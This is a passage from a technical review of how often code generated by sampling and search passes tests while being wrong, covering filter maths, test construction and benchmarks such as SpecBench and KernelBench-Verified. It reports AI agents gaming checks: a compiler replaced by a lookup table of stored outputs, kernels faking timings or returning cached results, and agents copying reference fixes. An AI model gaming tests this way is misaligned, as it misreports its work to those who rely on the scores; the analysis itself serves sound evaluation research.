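If the penalty for accepting a hack is 4 times the benefit of a correct program, only the first attempt is worth making. If the penalty equals the benefit, the break-even share of hacks among passing programs is 50%, so two attempts are worth making. If the penalty is 10 times the benefit, the break-even share is 9% and even the first attempt loses on average, which matches the study's finding that almost every model was useless at that penalty.

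The table also shows that the false positive rate levels off at an upper limit of 63%, the rate on hard tasks, once a run of failed attempts has made it nearly certain that the task is hard. The model has only two levels of difficulty and one rejection rate for all wrong programs, so it is too crude to predict the false positive rate for a particular task. It also doesn't separate hacks from bugs.

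#### What the false positives looked like

Stroebl and colleagues read 10 randomly chosen false positives, five from each benchmark, and found mistakes in logic, missed edge cases and slow code. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded decimals down to integers. The original tests missed this because they contained only integers. Another program mishandled an empty input, and a third took too long on large inputs. In a separate measurement, false positives also followed code style instructions less well than correct programs did.

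Some of these would not count as bugs under the earlier labelling rules. In one task, a program raises an error when given an empty list, but the extended tests require it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues say the task descriptions are often ambiguous about such cases, so "specification unclear" might be the better label.

None of the examples printed in the paper contains stored test answers. The paper says that weaker models produce fragile programs that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests". The programs in the examples do benefit from those limitations, but nothing in them suggests that they were fitted to the tests.

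Ten programs are too few to rule out hacks. If one false positive in ten were a hack, ten chosen at random would include none 35% of the time. Even if the share were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. At 200 samples for each of 150 tasks, one model writes 30,000 candidates, and the appendix's rates for Llama 3.1 8B imply that roughly 3,300 of them are false positives. If one candidate in 10,000 were a hack, there would be about three hacks among the false positives, and ten random picks would miss them all about 99% of the time.

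Stroebl and colleagues also did not investigate whether the models had seen the tests in training, although HumanEval and MBPP had been public for years. A model that had memorised the tests would have a higher $h$.

### Later evidence

In 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval and MBPP samples and added CodeContests programs from Brown and colleagues. Iyengar ran 80,403 distinct CodeContests programs against the public tests and then against all the tests. The CodeContests results are a more independent check than the reanalysis, but the programs come from Llama-3 and Gemma models, so they provide little evidence about how current generators behave.

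Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval+, this false positive rate rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This main result need not contradict the earlier one, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that Vicuna-7B solves 10% of tasks on one attempt and GPT-4o solves 85%. Then 1.4% of Vicuna's programs are wrong but pass the tests and 10% are correct, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For GPT-4o, 4.7% are wrong but pass and 85% are correct, so 5% of its passing programs are wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the tests far more often, presumably because their mistakes are subtler, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable. This advantage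 shrinks on hard tasks, where even a strong model is usually wrong.

In the CodeContests runs, no wrong program passed the public tests on most problems, but many passed on a few problems. A benchmark's average false-positive rate can therefore be far too high for most of its problems and far too low for the rest.

The split into easy and hard tasks persists with newer systems. Iyengar looked at the published results of 175 systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. No system resolved 26 of the issues, and 67 were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. On these tasks, a long run of samples would have the most opportunity to produce a false positive before a correct program.

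Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model also writes the filter tests. Two later works suggest that $b$ increases. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers judged 21% of model-written unit tests to be correct and complete, and 53.6% to be correct but incomplete. False positives came mainly from these gaps in coverage rather than from tests with wrong answers. *Verification Trap* (2026) shows that the gaps can include the inputs that the program handles incorrectly. When the prompt falsely stated that an input list was sorted, models asked to write tests included fewer unsorted lists, which would have exposed a program relying on the false statement.

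### Graded scores

With pass/fail tests, a hack that passes is worth no more than a correct program. A graded score removes this protection. Suppose the system measures how fast each program runs and returns the fastest one that passes, and suppose a hack always comes out fastest, because it skips the work. Then a single hack among the $n$ candidates is enough, and

$$P(\text{returns a hack}) = 1-(1-h)^n.$$

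For $h = 0.001$ this is 0.1% at $n = 1$, 1.0% at $n = 10$, 9.5% at $n = 100$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$. It no longer depends on $g$, so even a generator that is nearly always right is not protected. On the easy task above, taking the first passing program instead would return a hack at most 0.33% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that keeping high-scoring outputs can make a rare error common, even when the selection process has no representation of the weakness it rewards.

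Selecting by the number of tests passed has a milder effect than selecting by speed, because the number of tests passed has a maximum. When several candidates pass every test, they tie, and if one is chosen at random, the probability that it is a hack is again $\frac{h}{g+b+h}$. Speed has no such maximum, or at least none that limits hacks.

A hacked GPU kernel can score much higher than an honest one. People usually score kernels by their speed relative to a standard implementation, after checking that the output is correct. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), two generated kernels passed a check that accepted any output within a fixed distance of the correct one. Where the correct numbers were smaller than that distance, an output of all zeros passed. For two days, the researchers thought one such result was their best. These kernels came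 from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.8, with no training or search that rewarded speed. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times from an agent that could see the whole codebase. Some of its kernels could return a stored output after the first run.

The rate of such exploits can also be well above one in a thousand. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written by coding agents, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. If attempts were independent and every exploit beat every legitimate kernel, best-of-10 would return an exploit 79% of the time. That is an upper estimate, because the largest group, 259 kernels, did the calculation at lower numerical precision than the task required, which probably saves less time than skipping the calculation. The assumption that the exploit would be fastest is more realistic for another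 134 kernels, which overrode the timing functions to report artificially low runtimes. Training on the score can raise the rate further. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found a timing exploit in 82 of 250 kernels from an early stage of its reinforcement learning.

Usually neither side wins every comparison. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-$n$ as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In their main example, the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few extra samples help and many extra samples hurt. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

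$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 1 between the means gives $n^\star \approx 7$, and a gap of 2 gives about 3,000. A modest improvement in the score can therefore delay the problem by a factor of several hundred, but it doesn't prevent it. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a guide to the rough scale of the best $n$, not its exact value. They tested the theory on synthetic data and on scores from reward models (models trained to rate answers). Measured speeds with a few extreme hacks are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under its assumptions, selecting harder on an imperfect score either helps throughout, hurts throughout or has a single turning point.

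Stricter tests before the ranking reduce $h$ itself. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a faster baseline and hidden tests, then had two language models audit the 453 kernels that still beat the baseline. Both models flagged the same six, of which four were hacks, or 0.9% of the 453. At that rate, a kernel picked at random is unlikely to be a hack, but someone choosing the fastest of 100 such kernels for one task would have a 59% chance of having at least one hack among them.

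A cut-off can also limit the damage. The system could accept every program that is, for example, at least twice as fast as the baseline and choose among them at random, so that an implausibly fast hack has no advantage over a correct program that meets the cut-off. However, this ignores any real information the scores contain about which accepted program is better. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar compared fixed cut-offs with taking the patch that a model-based verifier scored highest. With 16 attempts per issue, taking the highest-scoring patch beat the best cut-off by 4.4 percentage points.

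## Counting wrong programs when the generator has not seen the tests

The filter tests can't show how many programs in a batch are wrong, because every program in the batch has passed them. Held-out tests can find many of the wrong ones. Published estimates of the share of passing programs that are wrong range from about 2% to over 60%, depending on the task and how thorough the filter tests are. None of these estimates includes a count of how many wrong programs are hacks.

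### Building the tests

A new test needs an input and the correct output, which usually comes from programs already known to be correct. Li and colleagues randomly changed the inputs of existing tests for each contest problem, for example by raising or lowering integers or swapping characters in strings. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each changed input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. For 6.3% of problems, complicated input formats kept them from reaching 200.

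Having many tests doesn't help much if they all have the same answer, because a program that always prints that answer passes. Li and colleagues therefore kept an evaluation problem only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs among them. A program that always prints the same thing can't pass such tests, but one that follows a crude rule still can. In the Backspace task, for example, a program could print YES whenever *t* is no longer than *s* and both strings end in the same letter. This gives the right answer for all four pairs in the example, two of which are YES and two NO. It is wrong for *s* = aba and *t* = ca, since typing *s* can never produce a c.

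Random changes can also produce inputs that the task rules out, such as Brown and colleagues' example of a zero where the description promises a positive integer. Correct programs may handle such an input differently, and agreement among 30 of them doesn't reliably show that the rest would agree. If one correct solution in 50 behaves differently, a random sample of 30 will include no such solution 55% of the time.

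Brown and colleagues ran the finished CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these solutions failed on 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions. Causes included invalid test inputs and tests that accept only one output when several are valid. The failures affected 29% of the problems, which doesn't mean that 29% of correct programs fail. Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 follow-up, *CodeContests+*, which found that only 67.1% of the mutated tests had valid inputs and that more than 4,000 problems had tests that reject nearly all correct submissions.

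To make new tests for the same dataset, Chambon and colleagues gave a language model the task description and one correct human solution, and had it write a small program that generates inputs. This should produce fewer invalid inputs than random changes do, because the model can read the limits in the description. They requested 10 such generators per problem and drew 15 inputs from each. The expected outputs came from human solutions, at least two of which had to agree on all 15 inputs.

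They also made a separate set of tests with large inputs, which are needed to catch slow programs. The original tests have a median of 18 to 31 characters of input and output combined, depending on the type of test, while the large ones have a median of 928. One reason for the gap is that Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so Li and colleagues could not collect them.

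#### When a correct program fails a new test

A test that rejects a supposedly correct solution may still be right. Chambon and colleagues list three possible explanations for such a failure: the test is invalid or too slow, the program has a bug that the old tests missed, or the task allows several answers. For one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions that had passed before, and also rejected three that were labeled correct. Manual inspection confirmed that those three labels were wrong. Deleting every test that a supposedly correct solution fails would have removed the evidence of these errors.

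As a compromise, they removed up to a set number of new tests per problem, choosing tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions ran out of time or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output. They then dropped any problem where more than 25% of the correct solutions still failed or more than 5% of the wrong ones still passed.

Some tests can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Brown and colleagues found this for 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. Two of those issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a candidate that doesn't sort the items passes only when they happen to come out in the right order. Sampling many candidates makes it likely that at least one will pass by chance. If 50 candidates share this mistake and each has a one in ten chance of passing, at least one will pass 99.5% of the time. Rerunning the tests a few times on each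 passing program removes most of the programs that passed by chance.

### Estimating the false positive rate

To see what their new tests added, Chambon and colleagues randomly sampled 300 problems and obtained usable tests for 257. They ran human submissions, already labelled correct or wrong, on the original tests alone and then on the original and new tests together. The figures below are from before they removed any bad tests.

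| Across 257 problems | Original tests | Original and new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions that pass, mean | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Wrong submissions that pass, median | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems where over 5% of wrong submissions pass | 81 | 27 |
| Problems where over 20% of wrong submissions pass | 43 | 8 |
| Correct submissions that pass, mean | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The first row, which Chambon and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the share of wrong programs that pass, as are Iyengar's figures. The share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how many candidates are correct. With a false positive rate of 2.11%, about 2% of the passing programs for a task are wrong if half of the candidates are correct, and 95% are wrong if only one in 1,000 is correct.

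The 95% figure is probably too pessimistic for sampled code. Contestants usually run the example tests before they submit, so their wrong submissions are often nearly correct, whereas about 99% of AlphaCode's candidates fail even the example tests.

The averages also hide large differences between problems, as they did in Iyengar's data. On one problem, 53% of 1,233 wrong submissions passed the original tests. The new tests cut this to 5% without failing any correct solutions. The original tests are no more reliable on problems for which the model wrote no usable tests. Chambon and colleagues examined 50 problems more closely and found 10 of this kind. On four of them, more than 5% of wrong submissions passed the original tests.

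#### Correcting for imperfect held-out tests

Held-out tests miss some wrong programs and reject some correct ones, so the share of a batch that fails them is not yet the false positive rate. Suppose $F$ of $P$ passing programs fail the held-out tests. Let $s$ be the share of wrong programs in the batch that these tests catch, $r$ the share of correct ones that they reject, and $\varphi$ the true share of wrong programs. Then

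$$\frac{F}{P} = \varphi s + (1-\varphi)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi = \frac{F/P - r}{s - r}.$$

The sample of 257 problems gives rough values for $s$ and $r$. The new tests cut the mean pass rate of wrong submissions from 8.27% to 2.11%, so they caught about three quarters of the wrong submissions that had passed the original tests. They also rejected about 10% of the correct ones. If 150 of 1,000 programs fail the new tests, then with $s = 0.75$ and $r = 0.10$ the false positive rate is 7.7%, about half the 15% that fail. About 92 of the 150 rejected programs are correct, and about 19 wrong programs remain undetected.

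The true value of $r$ is somewhat lower than 10%, since some of the rejected "correct" solutions had bugs. It also varies too much between problems for one problem's value to be used for another. The new tests rejected no additional correct solutions on 121 of the 257 problems, but rejected more than half of the correct solutions on 20. Anyone with a few trusted solutions for a task can measure $r$ for that task directly. Measuring $s$ requires wrong programs that pass the filter tests. If no human-written ones are available, one can insert bugs into a correct program instead, though the result is weak evidence of how well the tests catch hacks.

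### What counts of wrong programs have found

The best-known figures come from Li and colleagues in 2022. For each dataset, including an older collection of programming problems called APPS, they randomly chose 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
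| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Mostly no time limits |
| CodeContests before new tests and filtering | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after both | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The rate fell from 62% to 4%, or from 31 programs in 50 to 2 in 50. With so few programs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The two samples also cover different problems, because Li and colleagues dropped those with too few tests. The dropped problems probably had some of the highest rates, so the new tests don't account for all of the improvement.

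The last column matters more to someone who needs a program that meets the whole specification, because contest problems state a time limit. By that standard, the share of passing programs that were false positives fell only from 88% to 46%.

The rows are not a fair comparison of the datasets either, because Li and colleagues drew up to a million candidates per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval. They note that drawing fewer candidates tends to lower the rate.

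#### Repaired programs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models repair code, reports a much lower figure. Each model corrects a program into which another model has inserted bugs. In one check, experienced Python programmers read 100 repaired programs that had passed the tests and found no errors. In another, the researchers submitted 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference solution, 24 from each of nine models, to the online judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site with fuller hidden tests. The judge rejected four (1.85%), each from a different model.

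The two results are compatible. If the true rate were 1.85%, a sample of 100 would contain no wrong programs 15% of the time. With four rejections in 216, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.7%. The 216 exclude repairs identical to the reference solution, so the rate among all passing repairs should be lower.

This rate should not be applied to programs written from scratch. A repair starts from code that is nearly right, so the tests only have to catch whatever the model changed for the worse. The rejected repairs were heavier rewrites on average. About 25% of their edits were necessary, compared with 45% for the accepted ones, though four programs is a very small sample. For programs written from scratch, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a false positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. 6.5% of 101 is not a whole number,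 so the actual denominator may be different.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also describes models as hacking unit tests when they rewrite a whole program instead of fixing the faulty line. Such a rewrite may be a poor repair, but if it meets the specification it is correct, so it is not a specification hack.

### How a bug can pass sixteen tests

A small set of tests easily misses aliasing, a mistake in which two names in a program refer to the same list in memory, so that a change made through one name also shows up under the other. In an invented example, a program has to add to each number in a list the one on its left, using the original values throughout. A correct program copies the list first and reads the original values from the copy. The faulty program below doesn't make a copy.

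```python
old = row                      # should be: old = row[:]
for i in range(1, len(row)):
    row[i] = old[i] + old[i - 1]
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, 3, 5. The faulty program returns 1, 3, 6 because it has already changed the second number from 2 to 3 when it reaches the third. It always gives the right answer for lists of one or two numbers.

Suppose all 16 filter tests use lists of one or two positive numbers, and four of the eight reference tests use longer lists. The program then passes every filter test but fails those four reference tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* recommends checking that the tests reach every line of code, but that wouldn't help here because a list of two numbers already runs every line.

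Choosing tests for variety doesn't necessarily help either. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) have a model write 32 tests per task, then keep 16, because model-written tests tend to cluster around the most obvious inputs. They remove invalid tests, tests that repeat an input, and tests that give the same results as another test on all 16 candidate programs.

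Whether two tests look redundant by this last criterion depends on which mistakes the 16 candidates contain. If none of them has the aliasing bug, a test with three numbers may give the same results as a test with two, and the selection may discard the longer one. The discarded test could be the only one that catches a mistake that first appears thousands of draws later. The harm is limited in the training method that Nunez and Najafirad propose, because they reward programs for the share of reference tests passed, and the faulty program would earn only 0.5. The harm would be greater if someone used the 16 selected tests as the filter.

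The faulty program has an ordinary bug, not a hack. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a closely related bug, a nested list whose inner lists are all the same object, in its catalogue of common Python defects.

### How many of the false positives are hacks

None of these counts separates hacks from bugs. Li and colleagues required tests with different outputs, evidently to catch constant answers, but they don't report how many of the 31 wrong programs gave constant answers. The wrong programs in the 257-problem sample are human submissions, so they provide no evidence about what a model writes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* doesn't classify its four rejected repairs as hacks or bugs. The ten false positives that Stroebl and colleagues read were not obvious hacks, but ten is too few to be conclusive.

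Every hack is a false positive, so the number of false positives is an upper limit on the number of hacks. In the samples checked, at most 2 of the 50 programs from the final version of CodeContests were hacks. The limit for the original version is 31 of 50, which is too high to be informative. At most 4 of the 216 repairs were hacks, if LeetCode's tests caught all the wrong ones.

A generator that has not seen the tests can still produce a few kinds of hack. The simplest is a program that always prints the same answer. If each test has one yes-or-no answer and both answers are equally likely, a program that always prints YES passes two tests a quarter of the time and five tests about 3% of the time. It has almost no chance of passing on a task like Backspace, where a single test can contain thousands of questions.

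The generator can also copy answers from the examples in the task description. A program that only looks up those answers passes AlphaCode's first filter, but it does not pass a further set of about 200 tests unless its default output is right for all of them.

Memorised answers are harder to rule out, since the HumanEval and CodeContests tests were public before any recent model was trained. A program that reproduces a memorised solution is correct and still works on fresh inputs, so fresh inputs distinguish it from a hack that only returns memorised outputs. Writing new held-out tests is therefore safer than reusing published ones, even good ones.

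A quick check before sampling can show whether the filter tests exclude the first two kinds of hack. Someone can write the hacks by hand, with one constant program for each common output and one table of the example answers, and run them on the tests. If any passes, the filter can't exclude that kind of hack. If they all fail, the simplest hacks should be absent from the batch, whatever the generator writes.

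The number of held-out tests a program fails doesn't determine its label. A program that always returns the same answer on a yes-or-no task fails about half of them, and so does the aliasing program in the example above.

A labelled count therefore requires someone to read the code. If a reader checked 300 false positives chosen at random and found no hacks, the share of hacks among false positives would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to the same mix of tasks.

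## Counting hacks when the generator can see the tests or their results

A generator that can read the filter tests can pass them with a hack without guessing the answers. A program that guesses at random on ten yes-or-no tests passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, but a model with those tests in its prompt can copy the ten answers into a table and pass every time. The chance that a candidate is a passing hack, written $h$ in the earlier formulas, then depends on how often the model writes such tables and hardly at all on how hard the answers are to guess.

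Test results can reveal the expected answers even if those answers are hidden. Suppose the model is given the ten inputs and, after each attempt, the number of tests it passed. It can start with a table that answers NO to every input, change one entry at a time and keep each change that raises the score. The table will be correct by the eleventh program at the latest. If the model were told only whether all ten tests had passed, it could need up to 1,024 attempts. Ordinary debugging can have a similar effect without any plan to cheat. A model that adds a condition to make a failing test pass has fitted the program more closely to that test, and the condition may be wrong for other inputs.

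Feedback also affects how to count hacks, because a trick found in one round can carry over into every later program. If ten programs inherit a hack from a common ancestor, counting them as ten discoveries instead of one overstates how often the model finds the trick.

### Thirty large tasks with visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this setting, built from 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. For each task, an agent gets a specification, some skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run after every edit. Another 93 tests, on average, stay hidden.

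The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests mostly combine features. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, while a held-out test may use all three in one query. The reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure hacking by the difference between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

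They ran about 2,000 trials with three coding agents: Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source OpenCode (using several other models). An outer program chose which version of the code the agent should edit next. With the AIDE strategy, it kept a tree of versions and expanded the one with the best visible score. With Linear, it had the agent edit a single version repeatedly and returned the last one. Autoresearch worked the same way as Linear but kept the version with the best visible score.

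Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores with all three strategies, so its programs failed roughly half of the held-out tests. No strategy was best for every agent. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

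The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference solution's length. (The abstract gives 28 points without specifying that this is the 90th percentile.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length predicts the gap in any single run poorly, accounting for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21).

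More search didn't close the gap, which Zhao and colleagues tracked at each step for typical runs and at the 90th percentile. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller typical gaps than OpenCode, but theirs widened in later steps. The 90th-percentile gaps persisted throughout and often grew. Autoresearch kept the typical gap flatter, though still above zero.

#### A table in place of a compiler

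The most blatant hack came from a Codex run on the C compiler task. Early in the run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new version hashes the source code it receives, looks up the hash in the table and produces a program that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler.

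This is special-casing by any of the rules discussed earlier. The selection rule mattered as much as the generator, because the visible score gave partial credit, and a program scoring 97% is chosen over one scoring 53% however many honest compilers the search has produced. A strict filter that keeps only programs passing every visible test would have rejected both versions, at least until Codex filled in the missing entries. A near-perfect visible score is also no evidence that the agent could do the task, since only the table came close to a perfect score on this run.

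### How much of the gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirement that the specification lacks, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets. They conclude that a program with a gap must have gamed the visible tests. This doesn't follow, because ordinary bugs also widen the gap.

Tests that combine features are harder to pass, even for a program that was not fitted to any tests. Suppose each feature works in 90% of its uses, independently of the others. The program passes 90% of the single-feature tests but only $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the tests that combine three features, a gap of 17 points. With five features per test, the gap is 31 points. Debugging widens the gap further, because the agent fixes the failures it can see and gets no report of the rest.

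An example of the most common failure in *SpecBench* comes from the SQL task, where agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns and tables a query refers to. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues write that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking", and they describe deliberate exploits as rare. By the labelling rules used here, the program has an ordinary bug, since none of its code depends on particular test inputs or outputs. Its parts match the visible tests one for one, but this need not mean it is a hack. They also match the chapters of a typical SQL manual, and a programmer who had never seen the tests might well have started the same way.

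One compiler was not developed against the *SpecBench* tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of code under human supervision, using GCC's suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests containing invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` outside any loop. The compiler accepted most of these programs.

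Zhao and colleagues conclude that hacking also occurs in work guided by humans. A simpler explanation is that GCC's suite checks only valid programs, so everyone involved overlooked the requirement. These 61 tests also don't fit the benchmark's design, because they check a separate kind of behaviour instead of combining features from the visible tests. For comparison, the median gap for AIDE runs on this task was 55 points. Some runs had a gap of zero because their compilers didn't work at all, so a small gap isn't a sign of quality either.

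#### Evidence from richer tests and longer searches

If agents fail on combinations of features only because they never see any, adding some to the visible tests should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this and got mixed results. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but with only 11 held-out tests, that is a difference of about three tests. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, which suggests that combining the features was itself hard.

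On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The paper attributes this to the agent struggling with conflicting demands. But a struggling agent should also do worse on the visible tests, which would narrow the gap, so memorised answers may also have contributed.

The gap grew during long searches, which is better evidence for their view, because more work should have closed some of the gaps if they came only from unfinished work. Later edits often seem to have improved results on the visible tests more than they improved the program. Some of those edits may have been narrow patches for particular tests, which would make them small hacks.

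The size of the gap can still help in deciding which programs to read. In *BAITBENCH*, most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, including runs the judge labelled honest, but the median gap was much larger for runs labelled as hacks. This is only a consistency check, because the judge had access to the held-out scores when it labelled the runs.

A third set of tests would separate the two explanations better. It would check single features, like the visible tests, but with new inputs. If a program passes a share $s_{\text{fresh}}$ of them, the gap splits into two parts:

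$$\Delta = (s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{fresh}}) + (s_{\text{fresh}} - s_{\text{held-out}}).$$

The first part shows how closely the program is fitted to the tests the agent saw, and the second shows how much worse it does when features have to work together. For the table presented as a compiler, the first part would be about 97 points, because no new program is in the table. For the SQL program, most of the 65 points would probably be in the second part. The first part would still include some ordinary bugs, because when an agent fixes only the bugs it can see, the visible score overstates how well the program works.

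### Selecting actions instead of finished programs

Selection among many candidates doesn't always produce many hacks. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested best-of-*n* selection of single actions. At each turn, a generator proposes four or eight next commands. Before any of them is run, a second, stronger model (the selector) picks the one that seems most likely to make progress, and the computer runs only that command. They used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task, two generators and two selectors.

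Selection raised the pass rate of one generator, Qwen3.6-35B, from 47.5% to 52.8% with four options per turn and 55.2% with eight. The other generator, K2-Horizon-375B, rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four options and 76.7% with eight. To find out whether cheating explained the gains, Bhandari and colleagues had another model examine all 2,300 passing attempts. They gave it access to the tests, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt.

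It labelled 17 attempts as hacks: 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with it (0.7%). None of the settings differed significantly from its baseline. With so few hacks, the true rate with selection could be anywhere from about a quarter of the baseline rate to three times that rate, assuming the attempts were independent. They probably weren't fully independent, because at least 12 of the 17 hacks were on five of the 89 tasks.

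On one of those tasks, a program crashed during its final clean-up, and in three attempts the agent made it exit before the clean-up began. The memory check in the final tests didn't detect this. On another task, also in three attempts, the agent downloaded the source code of the OCaml programming language and copied its developers' one-line fix. Copying the fix is cheating if the aim is to measure the agent's ability, but the repaired program is presumably correct, so it wouldn't be a specification hack in a batch of programs that someone wants to use.

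In one of 1,870 passing attempts, the selector itself picked the shortcut. The task description was ambiguous, and the selector chose an action that searched for the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next few turns, it kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues note that selecting only for progress can favour such shortcuts.

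#### Why the result differs from SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, AIDE and Autoresearch kept programs based on their scores on the visible tests, which favored programs that raised the score by a trick. Bhandari and colleagues had their selector judge each action before anyone ran it. The results of the final tests came only after the attempt ended, so they played no part in the choice. A hack could still pass those tests, but no score rewarded the selector for finding one.

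The definitions differ at least as much. The gap in *SpecBench* includes every failure to combine features, while the Terminal-Bench judge looked for tampering with the tests, copied solutions and answers fetched from elsewhere. The judge would presumably have accepted the SQL program as an honest attempt. Bhandari and colleagues also had no further held-out tests, so they could not tell how many of the 2,300 attempts passed with ordinary bugs. The 0.7% is the judge's estimate of cheating among passing attempts, so it can't be compared with a 45-point gap between two test scores.

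### GPU kernels and the definition of a hack

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. All four people who wrote *SpecBench* also worked on this study, at the same company, Weco AI, so it isn't an independent check. The team built a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it improves the agent's results on hidden data. They then measured how often different versions of the agent hacked GPU kernel tasks, which had not been used to choose the rewrites.

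Each agent had 20 steps to speed up a kernel and saw only how fast the kernel ran in isolation. Afterwards, Srikanth and colleagues put the kernel into the code that trains a small language or image model. They counted a hack if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost more than half of that speed-up during training or crashed. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training code and averaged the speeds over three runs of each.

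By this rule, the original agent hacked 55% of the combinations, an intermediate version 39% and the final version 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked 39%, only three more of the 38 combinations than the final version. It isn't clear which rewrites lowered the rate. One that may have helped is an instruction, added to every coding prompt in the final version, to write solutions that work generally because a hidden test will score the code.

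The rule may also count correct kernels as hacks if the speed-up in training refers to the whole training step. Suppose a kernel takes up 10% of each step and a correct rewrite doubles its speed. Training is then only about 5% faster, which is far less than half of the kernel's own speed-up, so the rule would count the rewrite as a hack.

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included in an appendix to *SpecBench*, did measure the speed of the whole training process. It covered 43 kernel tasks with three models and searches of 100 steps. A kernel counted as a hack if it was faster in isolation but gave no speed-up in training or failed there. This rule has a different weakness, which is that it can count a rewrite with no real effect as a hack. Such a rewrite can look slightly faster in isolation through random variation in timing, especially when the search keeps the best of many measurements,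 and in training it would show no gain about half the time.

| Source | What counts as a hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, earlier study | Faster in isolation, no faster in training | 73.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Loses over half of its speed-up in training, or crashes there | 32–55% |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | Reading the code confirms a hack | 0.9% |

The agents and tests differ between these rows, so the definition doesn't explain all of the difference. The last row also covers only kernels that had already passed hidden tests and beaten a faster baseline, which would have removed many hacks before anyone read the code. Still, a 39% rate based on lost speed is weak evidence of how many kernels contain a trick that a reader would recognise.

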